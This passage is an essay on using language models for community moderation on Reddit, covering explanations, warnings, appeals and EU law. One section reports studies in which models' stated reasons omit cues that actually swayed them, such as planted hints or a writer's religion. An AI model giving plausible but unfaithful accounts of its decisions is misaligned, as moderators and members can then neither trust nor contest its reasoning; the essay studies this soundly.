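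Neumann and colleagues conclude that writing prompts is not enough for meaningful community governance, and that models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. This argument is much stronger when the software removes posts by itself than when it queues them for moderators to review. Moderators who review the queue carefully still get most of the practice in applying the rules, though their community still doesn't own the model.

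### Moderators who did more after adopting bots

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2024) examined 156 subreddits and found that volunteers did more moderation after their communities adopted bots, an earlier kind of automation, particularly under rules that call for judgment. The prediction about lost expertise assumes the opposite, that moderators do less once software takes over some of their work.

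A likely explanation is that the bots removed the obvious spam and badly formatted titles, which left people with more time for difficult cases. If so, automation gave moderators more practice in the work that requires knowledge of the community. Growth could also explain the extra work, since communities often adopt bots because they are growing, and larger communities need more moderation. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but seldom remove it. A bot's mistakes also create work, since someone has to restore the comments it wrongly removed.

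It is doubtful whether the result carries over to language models. A pattern-matching bot can't answer questions of kindness, so it leaves them to people. A language model takes over some of those questions, so it is less clear how moderators would use the time it saves. They might explain decisions to members or discuss what their rules should mean, and either would maintain their expertise. They might also spend less time on Reddit, which would be reasonable for unpaid volunteers.

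Doing more work also doesn't necessarily give moderators more control. They could spend twice as long on the queue and still have no say over which model fills it.

Reddit's staggered release of Rules Hub would allow a test of some of this. Communities created on or after July 5, 2026 were to get access automatically as the release reached them, while those created a few days earlier had to wait. The two groups should have been very similar on average at first, so a later difference in how much their moderators did, or how often they rewrote their rules, would probably be due to the tool. Reddit has the records for this comparison. The comparison would show what happens to people who start out with a language model, but not whether a team with ten years of experience would lose its expertise.

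## Whether the reason a model gives is the reason it acted

When the newcomer asked why the comment about entrenched habits was removed, the log showed only "Matched: 'tren'". A language model can give a much better answer. If it flags "How sweet that you tried. Perhaps walking is more your level", it can also output the reason, which is that the comment sounds like praise but implies that the beginner isn't up to the sport. A good moderator might give the same reason. Such explanations are the best reply to the complaint that language models are opaque. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers, but people may not need to if each decision comes with an explanation in plain English.

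The reply works only if the explanation both describes the comment correctly and gives the model's actual reason for flagging it. The comment is condescending, but the model may have flagged it for another reason.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to what produced the verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that earlier studies found models' explanations of their own answers convincing, but that it was unclear whether the explanations were accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction, and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation that mentions the main cause of a verdict but omits a minor one is more faithful than one that omits both.

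Automod's log entry accurately records why the comment was removed, but it doesn't justify the removal. The match in "entrenched", together with the rule's other conditions, fully caused the removal, even though an exercise forum would have no reason to forbid that word. A language model's explanation, by contrast, may give an excellent reason for removing the comment that had little influence on the model's decision.

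The reason a model gives can differ from the reason it acted because the model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, one likely token after another. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the verdict, but the verdict may also depend on things the model never wrote down.

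The timing of a platform's request for an explanation also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, notes that a model can give different explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. A platform that asks for a reason only after a member complains gets a newly written explanation of an earlier decision, possibly from a model that would now decide differently.

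### Changing a detail the explanation leaves out

Researchers test a model's explanation by changing the input, since nobody can read out the model's full reasoning and compare the two. If changing a detail changes the verdict, the detail mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a 2023 version of this test that inserts random adjectives before nouns. If an inserted word changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the new explanation, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

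A moderator could test a model's explanation by changing one detail of a comment. Suppose someone on an exercise forum writes, "Muslim lifter here. That squat is a joke. Fix your back before you add weight." The model flags the comment and explains that it mocks a beginner's effort. The moderator changes "Muslim" to "Christian" and submits it again. The model passes the new version and explains that it is blunt but gives useful advice. Both explanations are plausible, but neither mentions religion, the only thing that changed.

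One pair is weak evidence, because a model can give different verdicts on the same borderline comment. The moderator would need to test many comments in both versions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 comments, the model flags only the Muslim version of 60 and only the Christian version of 20. Random variation should produce about as many differences in each direction, so an imbalance this large almost certainly means that the stated religion affects the verdicts. The share of comments flagged is 4 percentage points higher for the Muslim versions. The moderator can then read the explanations for those 80 comments and count how many give religion as a reason.

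Dialect is harder to test. The moderator might compare "You lifting like you tryna get hurt" with "You are lifting as if you are trying to get hurt". If the model flags only the first version, dialect may be the cause, but the second version is also stiffer and arguably more polite.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) used single-word swaps to audit commercial moderation services. In one example, "Being Asian is fun" received an average toxicity score of 0.21 and "Being White is fun" received 0.33. A moderator who expected bias only against minorities might not have checked for this difference. Because the audit compared scores, it could reveal unequal treatment but not unfaithful explanations.

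A companion test changes something the explanation does mention. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) proposes this for models that handle both images and text. If a model gives the word "joke" as its reason for flagging a comment, the moderator can replace "is a joke" with "needs work". If the model still flags the comment, the word probably wasn't decisive. The test can mislead when a comment contains two insults, since either alone could be enough for a flag and removing one would then change nothing.

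A pattern rule passes both tests by design. It stops firing when someone deletes the matching text, and it isn't affected by changes to anything it doesn't check. Its report is therefore faithful, but the rule can still be unfair. A word list that includes slang from one dialect will flag speakers of that dialect more often than other people, even though the log accurately records every match.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

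Young (2026) recounts earlier research on this question in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and tested two models that write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

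Young extended the test to 12 downloadable models. Each answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint, as the results for the five hints that added text to the prompt show.

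| Hint in the prompt | Influenced cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge an appeal to their own earlier answer or to an expert. A moderation prompt could easily contain a similar cue, such as a note that three members have reported the comment or that another filter has flagged it. The model might base its decision on the note but cite the comment's tone in its explanation.

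These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young combined keyword searches with three other models as judges, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and an omission is less serious if the stated reasons also contributed to the answer.

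Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from moderation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used more similar tasks, in which seven models accepted or rejected applicants for job interviews, loans and university places. Another language model suggested details that might affect the decisions, so the researchers didn't have to think of them all, and then wrote versions of each application with and without each detail. A detail counted as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the deciding model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

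Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it cited the applicant's debts as the reason for rejecting one, and good credit that outweighed those debts as the reason for approving the other. Other unmentioned influences included the formality of the writing and proficiency in English, which is worrying for any forum where people write casually or in a second language. The effects were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points in the hiring task, and models often mentioned a detail that another model had left out.

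### Evidence that explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations are informative despite these omissions. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a job. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

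gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, explanations removed 30% of the errors (0.09 / 0.30), which is a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to the basis of their own decisions, so their explanations aren't simply good guesses.

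However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share was around 7% for frontier models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A moderator who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Such cases didn't usually involve attempts to hide prejudice, though. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race made no difference.

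Judgments about unkind comments may be harder to explain than judgments about incomes. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked four open models whether texts were toxic and why, then questioned them about their reasons. When a model had called a text toxic, they asked whether each reason was enough on its own. The first explanations looked plausible, but the models were generally poor at upholding their reasons and sometimes gave inconsistent or irrelevant ones.

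The test's standard is debatable, since a moderator might reasonably remove a comment for two minor faults together but not for either alone. The test also measures consistency rather than faithfulness, and the largest model had only 70 billion parameters. But such explanations would probably confuse a moderator trying to learn from them where the forum draws the line on kindness.

### What explanations do to reviewers

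A written reason can also affect the person who is supposed to check the verdict. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 people to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some saw only the tweets, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, which the researchers had told to argue either that the tweet was hateful or that it was not.

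Without an explanation, people gave the non-hateful tweets an average rating of 3.16. Short GPT-3 arguments that these tweets were hateful raised the average to 3.64, and short arguments that they were not lowered it to 2.73. For the hateful tweets, short arguments that they were hateful had practically no effect, but step-by-step arguments raised their average rating from 3.96 to 4.39. When people saw arguments for both sides together, their average ratings barely changed.

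The researchers also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure probably overstates the effect. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority label differed from the one given by people who had seen no explanation. But different people rated the tweets each time, only three rated each tweet, and the researchers had deliberately chosen half of the tweets because earlier annotators disagreed about them. So some labels would have changed even without an explanation. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations were persuasive.

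Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a similar advantage for showing more than one side. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46% of the single-suggestion group still chose correctly, compared with 74% of the group that saw arguments for and against. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision took 204 seconds with a single suggestion and 236 seconds with the arguments.

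This experiment doesn't show how much harm the rationale did, because every suggestion came with one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, compared advice with and without explanations. Explanations increased the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it if it had no explanation and 37.7% if it had one, which was not a significant difference. The explanations may have made people slightly more willing to agree, but they didn't help them spot mistakes.

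Experienced moderators may be harder to mislead. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, gave 25 professional moderators from Snapchat 2,400 posts each. Some posts had labels on the harmful passages that identified the target and the type of abuse. The labels made the moderators 7.4% faster, saving 1.34 seconds per post, and didn't significantly change their accuracy, even on harmless posts that the system presented as violations. A general description of the broken rule didn't change their speed, and most of the moderators looked at it only when in doubt.

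The labels in that experiment came from a human-annotated dataset and were less persuasive in form than a fluent paragraph. Volunteer moderators probably fall between these professionals and the people in the other experiments. They know their community well, but many are untrained and review posts late at night.

### Two tools that supply reasons

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which moderators could in principle download and run themselves, reasons about how a written policy applies to content before giving a verdict. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers can read the reasoning "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". OpenAI first developed this approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Rewarding the right verdict encourages useful reasoning, but it doesn't check whether that reasoning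 is a true account of how the model reached the verdict.

The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was supposed to apply. A moderator could therefore read an explanation based on a rule the forum doesn't have. OpenAI avoided training the model to write a particular kind of reasoning, partly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. The verdicts are also far from perfect. In an internal test that required correct verdicts under several policies at once, the larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

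What moderators can learn about a decision also depends on whether the platform shows them the model's reasoning. Young searched each model's reasoning and final answer for words related to the hints. GPT-OSS-120B, on which the larger moderation model is based, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of the cases where the hint influenced it, and in its final answer in none. The models were asked to choose between four options, so a short final answer was unlikely to discuss hints, and Young didn't test the moderation model itself. But a platform that hides the reasoning and shows moderators only a summary could be hiding the part more likely to reveal what influenced the decision.

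Many Reddit communities keep a list of standard removal reasons, from which a moderator picks one to explain a removal. In March 2026, Reddit introduced an AI tool that suggests reasons from this list based on the content the moderator is removing, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Reddit said the tool is mainly useful for communities with very long lists. Moderators were divided, and one popular comment called the feature "AI crap I have to scroll past".

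When a moderator has already decided to remove a post, the AI's suggested reason can only be a guess about the moderator's reason. Suppose a moderator removes "snitches get stitches" because the phrase has started fights before, and the AI suggests "No threats". The moderator can see that this is wrong and choose another reason, but accepting the suggestion takes one tap. The member would then receive a plausible explanation that wasn't the moderator's reason. Moderators could also choose an inaccurate reason from an ordinary menu, and removals often came with no reason before, so the tool may still leave members better informed overall.

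### Checking a reason against the post

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if moderators treat it as a claim about the comment. Suppose the model flags the experienced lifter's comment, "Your form is terrible. Use less weight or you'll hurt your back", and explains that the comment insults the beginner's body. The moderator can see that it criticises only the lift, so the stated reason is wrong. If the model instead explains that the criticism was harsh and unsolicited, the moderator can look at the original post and find that the beginner asked for tips. Either check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

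Explanations can also help moderators improve a rule. If a model explains several decisions by saying that any criticism of technique is unkind, the moderators know what to clarify, although they still have to test the new wording. They could not learn this from a score of 0.8 alone.

If a moderator reads the condescending comment, agrees that it belittles the beginner and keeps it removed for that reason, the model's explanation accurately describes the moderator's decision, whatever caused the original flag. But this is true only if the moderator is willing to restore the comment when the reason is wrong. Someone who approves two hundred removals without reading the comments is only approving the model's decisions, not judging the comments themselves.

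Even a careful moderator can't detect unequal treatment by checking reasons one at a time. In the imaginary test on the exercise forum, "mocks a beginner's effort" and "blunt but gives useful advice" are both fair descriptions of the same comment. Someone would have to compare the two versions to see the problem, but a review queue contains only the version the member wrote.

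## What members need: advance notice, a reason and an appeal

Ordinary members can't preview a rule, search the moderators' log or change a setting. When a comment is removed, its author would like to have known beforehand that it broke a rule, to learn the reason for the removal, and to have a way to appeal.

Many members lacked advance notice, a reason and an appeal long before language models arrived. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had lost a post. About 73% had not suspected that the post would be removed, and 42% didn't know it was gone until the researchers contacted them. Only 40% had received an explanation.

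Written rules had not prevented the surprise. Of the people surveyed, 71% said the community displayed its rules, and two-thirds of those said they had read them just before posting. However, the survey covered only people whose posts had been removed, so it leaves out everyone who avoided a removal by reading the rules.

### Warnings while a member is writing

Reddit's Post Guidance gives members notice before they post. Moderators write a regex or a list of keywords that must or must not appear in a post, along with a message. The software checks the draft as the member types, shows the message if the draft breaks the rule, and can block the post. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title has to end with a question mark. The regex `\?$` checks for one, and a member who leaves it out can add it before posting.

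*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the feature in 33 communities in the summer of 2023. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit at the time. When someone opened the posting page on a desktop computer, the software randomly assigned them to see the warnings or not, and the researchers tracked their activity in that community for 28 days.

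| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Drafts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People who saw warnings submitted about 7,000 fewer posts, but about 1,250 more of their posts stayed up, so roughly 8,200 fewer came down. The number of posts that stayed up rose by 5.8%, though the true effect could plausibly range from 0.6% to 11.2%. The roughly 35% reduction in Automod removals is much more certain.

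Moderators also had less to check. They review both Automod's removals and the posts that members report, and reports fell by 9%. The number of removals moderators made themselves didn't change significantly.

Warnings helped people who hadn't visited the community in the previous 90 days about as much as everyone else, which suggests that regulars also forget the rules or never learned them. The communities that had relied heavily on Automod gained the most, perhaps because they already had rules that were easy to turn into warnings.

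The 33 communities had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped some of them improve their rules, so an average community might gain less. The experiment also doesn't show how many people gave up on an acceptable post because a pattern wrongly matched it. But a mistaken warning is easier to deal with than a mistaken removal. On the exercise forum, Automod applied the steroid rule by removing the newcomer's comment without telling them. If the rule had triggered a warning instead, the newcomer would have seen a puzzling message about "tren" and could have replaced "entrenched" with another word.

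### What a warning can say about kindness

The warning about question marks works well because the member can see what is wrong, fix it, and be sure the new title satisfies the rule. A member warned about kindness can't be sure that a revision is kind enough. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention "be kind" as a rule that no regex can enforce and suggest that language models could extend the warnings to such rules, but they add that communities might then lose the fine control that patterns give them.

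Suppose the experienced lifter types "Your form is terrible. Use less weight or you'll hurt your back", and a language model checks the draft. A warning that the comment "may be unkind" would leave the lifter to guess what to change. A suggestion to replace "terrible" would be more useful, but the lifter would have to submit the new draft to find out whether it passed.

This still gives the lifter a kind of advance notice that Automod users usually lacked. If the same model with the same instructions will judge the published comment, the lifter can learn its probable verdict before posting, without understanding how the model works. The verdict on a borderline comment might change between the two checks. The lifter also wouldn't learn a rule for the next comment, but most people about to post want to know about the one they've just written.

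Whether the software warns or blocks matters more when a model judges the comment than when a rule checks for a question mark. An old friend who writes "You're an idiot. Give up" under news of a fourth marathon has context the model lacks, and should be able to ignore the warning. If the software blocks the comment instead, only the friend will see the mistake, because the comment never reaches the moderators' queue.

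A warning can be useful without identifying the exact line between kind and unkind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Twitter users who were asked to reconsider something offensive they had written created less offensive content afterwards. In another experiment that year, people became more civil when a tool warned them that a conversation might be turning hostile. In both cases the software only had to get people to reread what they had written, and a model can judge kindness well enough for that even if it is sometimes wrong.

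### The argument from secrecy

A pattern rule gives members advance notice only if they can read it. Many communities keep their filters secret, because people who know which words a filter blocks can avoid them. One argument is that members who never saw the pattern rules lose nothing when moderators replace those rules with a model that nobody can read.

The first premise is largely true on Reddit. Even Post Guidance shows members a rule only when they trigger it, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided linking particular communities to particular rules without the moderators' consent. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for some rules than for others. An advertiser who learns that the exercise forum blocks "dianabol" will spell it differently, but someone who learns that titles need a question mark will add one, which is what the moderators want.

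Wikipedia's edit filters are pattern rules that check a change to an article before the site saves it, and the volunteers who manage them can make each one public or private. Anyone can read the conditions of a public filter. Private filters are meant mainly for persistent abusers who would study the conditions to get around them, so only a limited group that includes Wikipedia's administrators can read those conditions. Everyone can still see a short description of what a private filter is for, and an editor can report a mistaken match. Automod keeps a community's whole configuration on one page, so moderators who want to publish only the harmless rules have to copy them out and keep the copy up to date.

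Post Guidance provides some evidence about what happens when people see a rule they have broken. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who saw warnings than from those who didn't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people changed their posts just enough to get past the software. Automod often has similar rules, so these posts tend to get past it too, and a human has to remove them.

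There are less suspicious explanations. Someone might honestly add the missing question mark to an off-topic post, so that a moderator has to remove it instead of Automod. The comparison is also no longer a fair experiment, because the warnings affected who submitted a post. Some evasion seems likely, but its extent is unclear.

Even with this evasion, the warnings did more good than harm. But the moderators in the experiment chose which rules to turn into warnings and could leave the rest in Automod, so the result doesn't mean communities should publish everything. The researchers recommend a similar division, with Automod for people who break rules deliberately and warnings for those who want to follow them.

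The second premise, that a secret rule gives members no notice, is weaker. Pattern rules are consistent enough that members can work out some of them from experience and tell each other. A moderator can reveal the one word that caught someone's comment without publishing the list, and a new team of moderators can publish the whole list. When a model enforces "be kind", the moderators have no hidden list of conditions to share. Because the pattern rules were secret, many members will notice little difference at first when a model takes over, but moderators will no longer be able to make the criteria public later.

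### Publishing the instructions

A model that judges meaning should make it safer for moderators to publish their instructions to it. People can get past a word list by rephrasing, but knowing the instruction "Don't insult people's bodies" doesn't help them much, because the obvious way to satisfy it is to stop making those insults. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also expect machine learning to make filters harder to evade than keyword or regex matching does.

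Publishing the instructions would still carry some risk. Detailed instructions usually contain exceptions, and a person who reads "Blunt criticism of technique is fine" may disguise an insult as advice about squats. People can also write text meant to confuse the model, which no human reader would take seriously. Moderators might reasonably keep an exception private if people had repeatedly abused it, just as Wikipedia keeps some of its filters private.

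Members would learn less from published instructions than from a published word list, because they would still have to guess how the model applies the instructions. If "be kind" is all the moderators wrote in the settings, they have already published everything they contributed by putting it on the rules page. Members would learn more from the platform's own instructions and threshold, but moderators may not have those to publish.

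### What an explanation does for the person who gets it

In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, members who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and slightly more likely to say they would post in the community again. Overall, 60% of respondents disagreed that their removal was fair and 24% agreed. The most common complaint in written comments, from 37% of those who answered, was that they didn't understand why their post had been removed.

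The content of an explanation seemed to matter more than its source. Of the 360 people who received an explanation, those who learned something new from it were more likely to consider the removal fair. Whether it came from a human or a bot made no significant difference, nor did whether it arrived as a public comment, a private message or a label on the post. The researchers suggest that human and bot explanations may have had similar effects because moderators often paste in standard text, which can be as general as a bot's.

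A language model could improve on this standard text by explaining what was wrong with a particular comment. The lifter would learn more from "This criticises the squat without saying how to improve it" than from a link to the rules. But the lifter could also point out that the comment had suggested using less weight.

Even a good explanation may not satisfy someone who objects to a vague rule. One survey respondent had a post removed because it didn't fit the community's "aesthetic". He knew the reason but disagreed with the moderators about what the aesthetic was, and thought he might post less in future.

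This may help explain why, surprisingly, among people who had noticed a community's rules, those who had read them before posting were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair. Some had tried to comply and lost the post anyway, and others complained that the rules were subjective or took too much work to follow. People who thought the rules were clear were more likely to accept the removal and to plan on posting again. A tool that makes vague rules easier to enforce could therefore increase the removals that members resent most.

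### Whether members break fewer rules afterwards

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine what people did after a removal, rather than whether they planned to post again. Those who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

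Newer research has found similar results. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 communities. After a removal, people tended to break fewer rules and get more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when they had received an explanation or guidelines.

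These studies can't fully separate the effect of an explanation from the moderators' choice to give one. A moderator is more likely to explain a rule to someone who seems to have made an honest mistake, and that person might have improved without the explanation. A platform could settle the question by randomly choosing which removals to explain, though it would have to deliberately withhold reasons from some members.

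Reddit moderators often post explanations publicly under the removed post, where people who have already joined the discussion can still read them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied whether these explanations affect other members. They collected 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million people on r/AskReddit and r/science, and compared members who had commented in a thread that contained a removal explanation in June 2022 with similar members who had not.

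The bystanders posted more and interacted more with others afterwards, but the quality of their posts didn't improve significantly. This is weak support for the idea that public explanations teach people the rules. The researchers also had no record of what anyone had read, so some bystanders may never have seen the explanation. By contrast, Shan and Qiu found that people seemed to learn from other members' removals, but they studied people who had lost posts of their own and may have paid closer attention.

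### Removals by software and by people

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) found that members took a removal better from a machine than from a person. They studied 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and divided the accounts that posted them into bots, moderators' personal accounts, and shared accounts that represent a whole moderation team. They then estimated how likely each member was to cut back sharply on posting, to keep having posts removed, or to do neither, which they called compliance.

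Members were most likely to comply after a bot removed their content. The estimated probability of compliance was about 5 percentage points lower when a personal account removed it and 8 points lower when a team account did. Members were also less likely to cut back on posting after a removal by a bot, by 7 points compared with personal accounts and 8.5 points compared with team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally. They think team accounts do worst because members can't tell whom they are dealing with and feel unable to appeal.

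However, the bots and the personal accounts explained very different kinds of removal. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned the member's account, such as low karma or a lack of verification, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. A newcomer with too little karma can come back later and has no reason to feel accused. The difference between bots and humans remained when the researchers compared removals for similar reasons, and it was largest for harmful or illegal content. But moderators may have handled the more difficult cases within each category themselves. The researchers observed what people did, not what they thought, so the explanation about taking things personally is a guess.

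Among members whose posts were removed for low-quality or harmful content, those who received longer, more elaborate explanations were more likely to have further posts removed. For formatting problems, explanations that set out the reasoning were associated with fewer repeat removals. Reasoning may help most when the member has a definite fault to correct. Moderators might also write more to people who seem likely to cause trouble again, which could explain the link between longer messages and further removals. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a language model should send a long explanation to everyone whose post it flags as unkind.

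Zhou and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies, both of which predate today's models. In the 2022 study, people's trust in moderation depended on their general assumptions about humans and machines, and they felt more in control when they could give the system feedback. In the 2023 study, referring people to general guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while a transparent explanation increased trust.

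None of this research separates language models from simpler bots. Zhou and colleagues identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the account name, so most of their cases probably involved pattern rules. Members may well react differently to a language model. When a bot flags the letters "tren" in "entrenched", the mistake is obviously mechanical and nobody needs to feel insulted. But a message from a model saying that someone belittled a beginner is a judgement of their behaviour, so it may lose the advantage of seeming impersonal.

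### What a member can argue

To contest a decision, a member has to argue against the actual reason for it. When that reason is a matched word or an account-age limit, the member often has either a very strong argument or almost none. The newcomer only had to point out that "entrenched" has nothing to do with steroids. But a member whose comment was removed because the account was 29 days old can't dispute the account's age, and can only ask for an exception or complain about the rule.

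A member can make more arguments against a judgment that a comment was unkind, but those arguments are harder to prove. The lifter could argue that "terrible" described the squat and not the person, that the beginner had asked for tips, or that a warning about an injury is kind. All three are reasonable, but a moderator could accept the first two and still think the comment was too harsh. The lifter couldn't prove that the moderator had made a mistake, whereas the newcomer could with "entrenched".

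A member who appeals may not know why the model ruled against their comment, since the reason it gives may not be the one that produced the decision. This matters less if a moderator reviews the comment independently, because the member can then argue with the moderator's reasons.

A successful appeal against a pattern rule can also help people who never complained, as the newcomer's did once the moderator fixed the steroid rule. If the lifter's appeal succeeds, a moderator can restore the comment and reword the model's instructions, but other members may still have to make the same appeal.

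Moderators often overrule software. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, a bot removed a comment and a human restored it in the next action in 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human. The logs don't show how many of the commenters had appealed, because a moderator can also find a mistake in the queue. They also can't show how many comments were wrongly removed and never reviewed.

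Appeals can't correct those cases if the members affected don't know about them. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, the 42% who hadn't noticed that their post was gone had no chance to appeal before the researchers contacted them. Reddit didn't notify people automatically, and signed-in members can still see their removed posts on their own profiles. A platform could fix this with a simple notification, whatever kind of filter it uses. Some people who wrote to the moderators learned little. One politely asked how to avoid the problem in future and got a one-sentence reply that didn't explain it.

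Even volunteer moderators can run a more formal process. On r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to challenge their opinions, a removed comment counts as a public warning, which its author can appeal. Members usually face a ban only after three removals. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) reports that the moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, or about 19 a day. That rate leaves a team some time to answer appeals.

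Software can remove far more than 19 comments a day, but each appeal still takes a volunteer's time. *AppealMod* (2023) proposes to reduce this work by making it harder to appeal. Extra steps may discourage people who only want to abuse the moderators, but they could also discourage a newcomer who isn't sure whether the comment is worth the trouble. Letting another language model decide the appeals would save the most time, but a member who thinks a machine misunderstood a joke would then have to rely on another machine to understand it.

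### Rights under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act makes some of these protections legal rights. Article 14 covers notice. As set out in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the article requires a company's terms to describe its restrictions on users' content and the tools it uses for moderation, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review". A general description of how Reddit uses language models could meet this requirement without telling the lifter how the model interprets "be kind".

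Article 17 requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. They must state the facts behind the decision, which law or term the content broke and why, whether they used automated means, and how the person can challenge the decision. The statement must be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, so citing only "be kind" would probably not be enough. But the article includes no test of whether the reason a model generates is what produced its verdict. It also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would cover many of the exercise forum's steroid advertisements.

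Article 20 lets people complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and it can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt. Under this article, a language model could remove the lifter's comment by itself, but qualified staff would have to supervise the decision on his or her complaint. Enarsson (2025) argues in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* that the EU's rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight.

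Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that the Act defines content moderation very broadly but grants these procedural rights only for the decisions listed in Article 17, such as removing a post. If a filter sends a post to the review queue but leaves it visible, the rights would probably not apply, because nothing has happened to the post yet. Hiding the post until a moderator approves it restricts its visibility, so the member who wrote it would have a good case for a statement of reasons, even if the post reappears the next morning.

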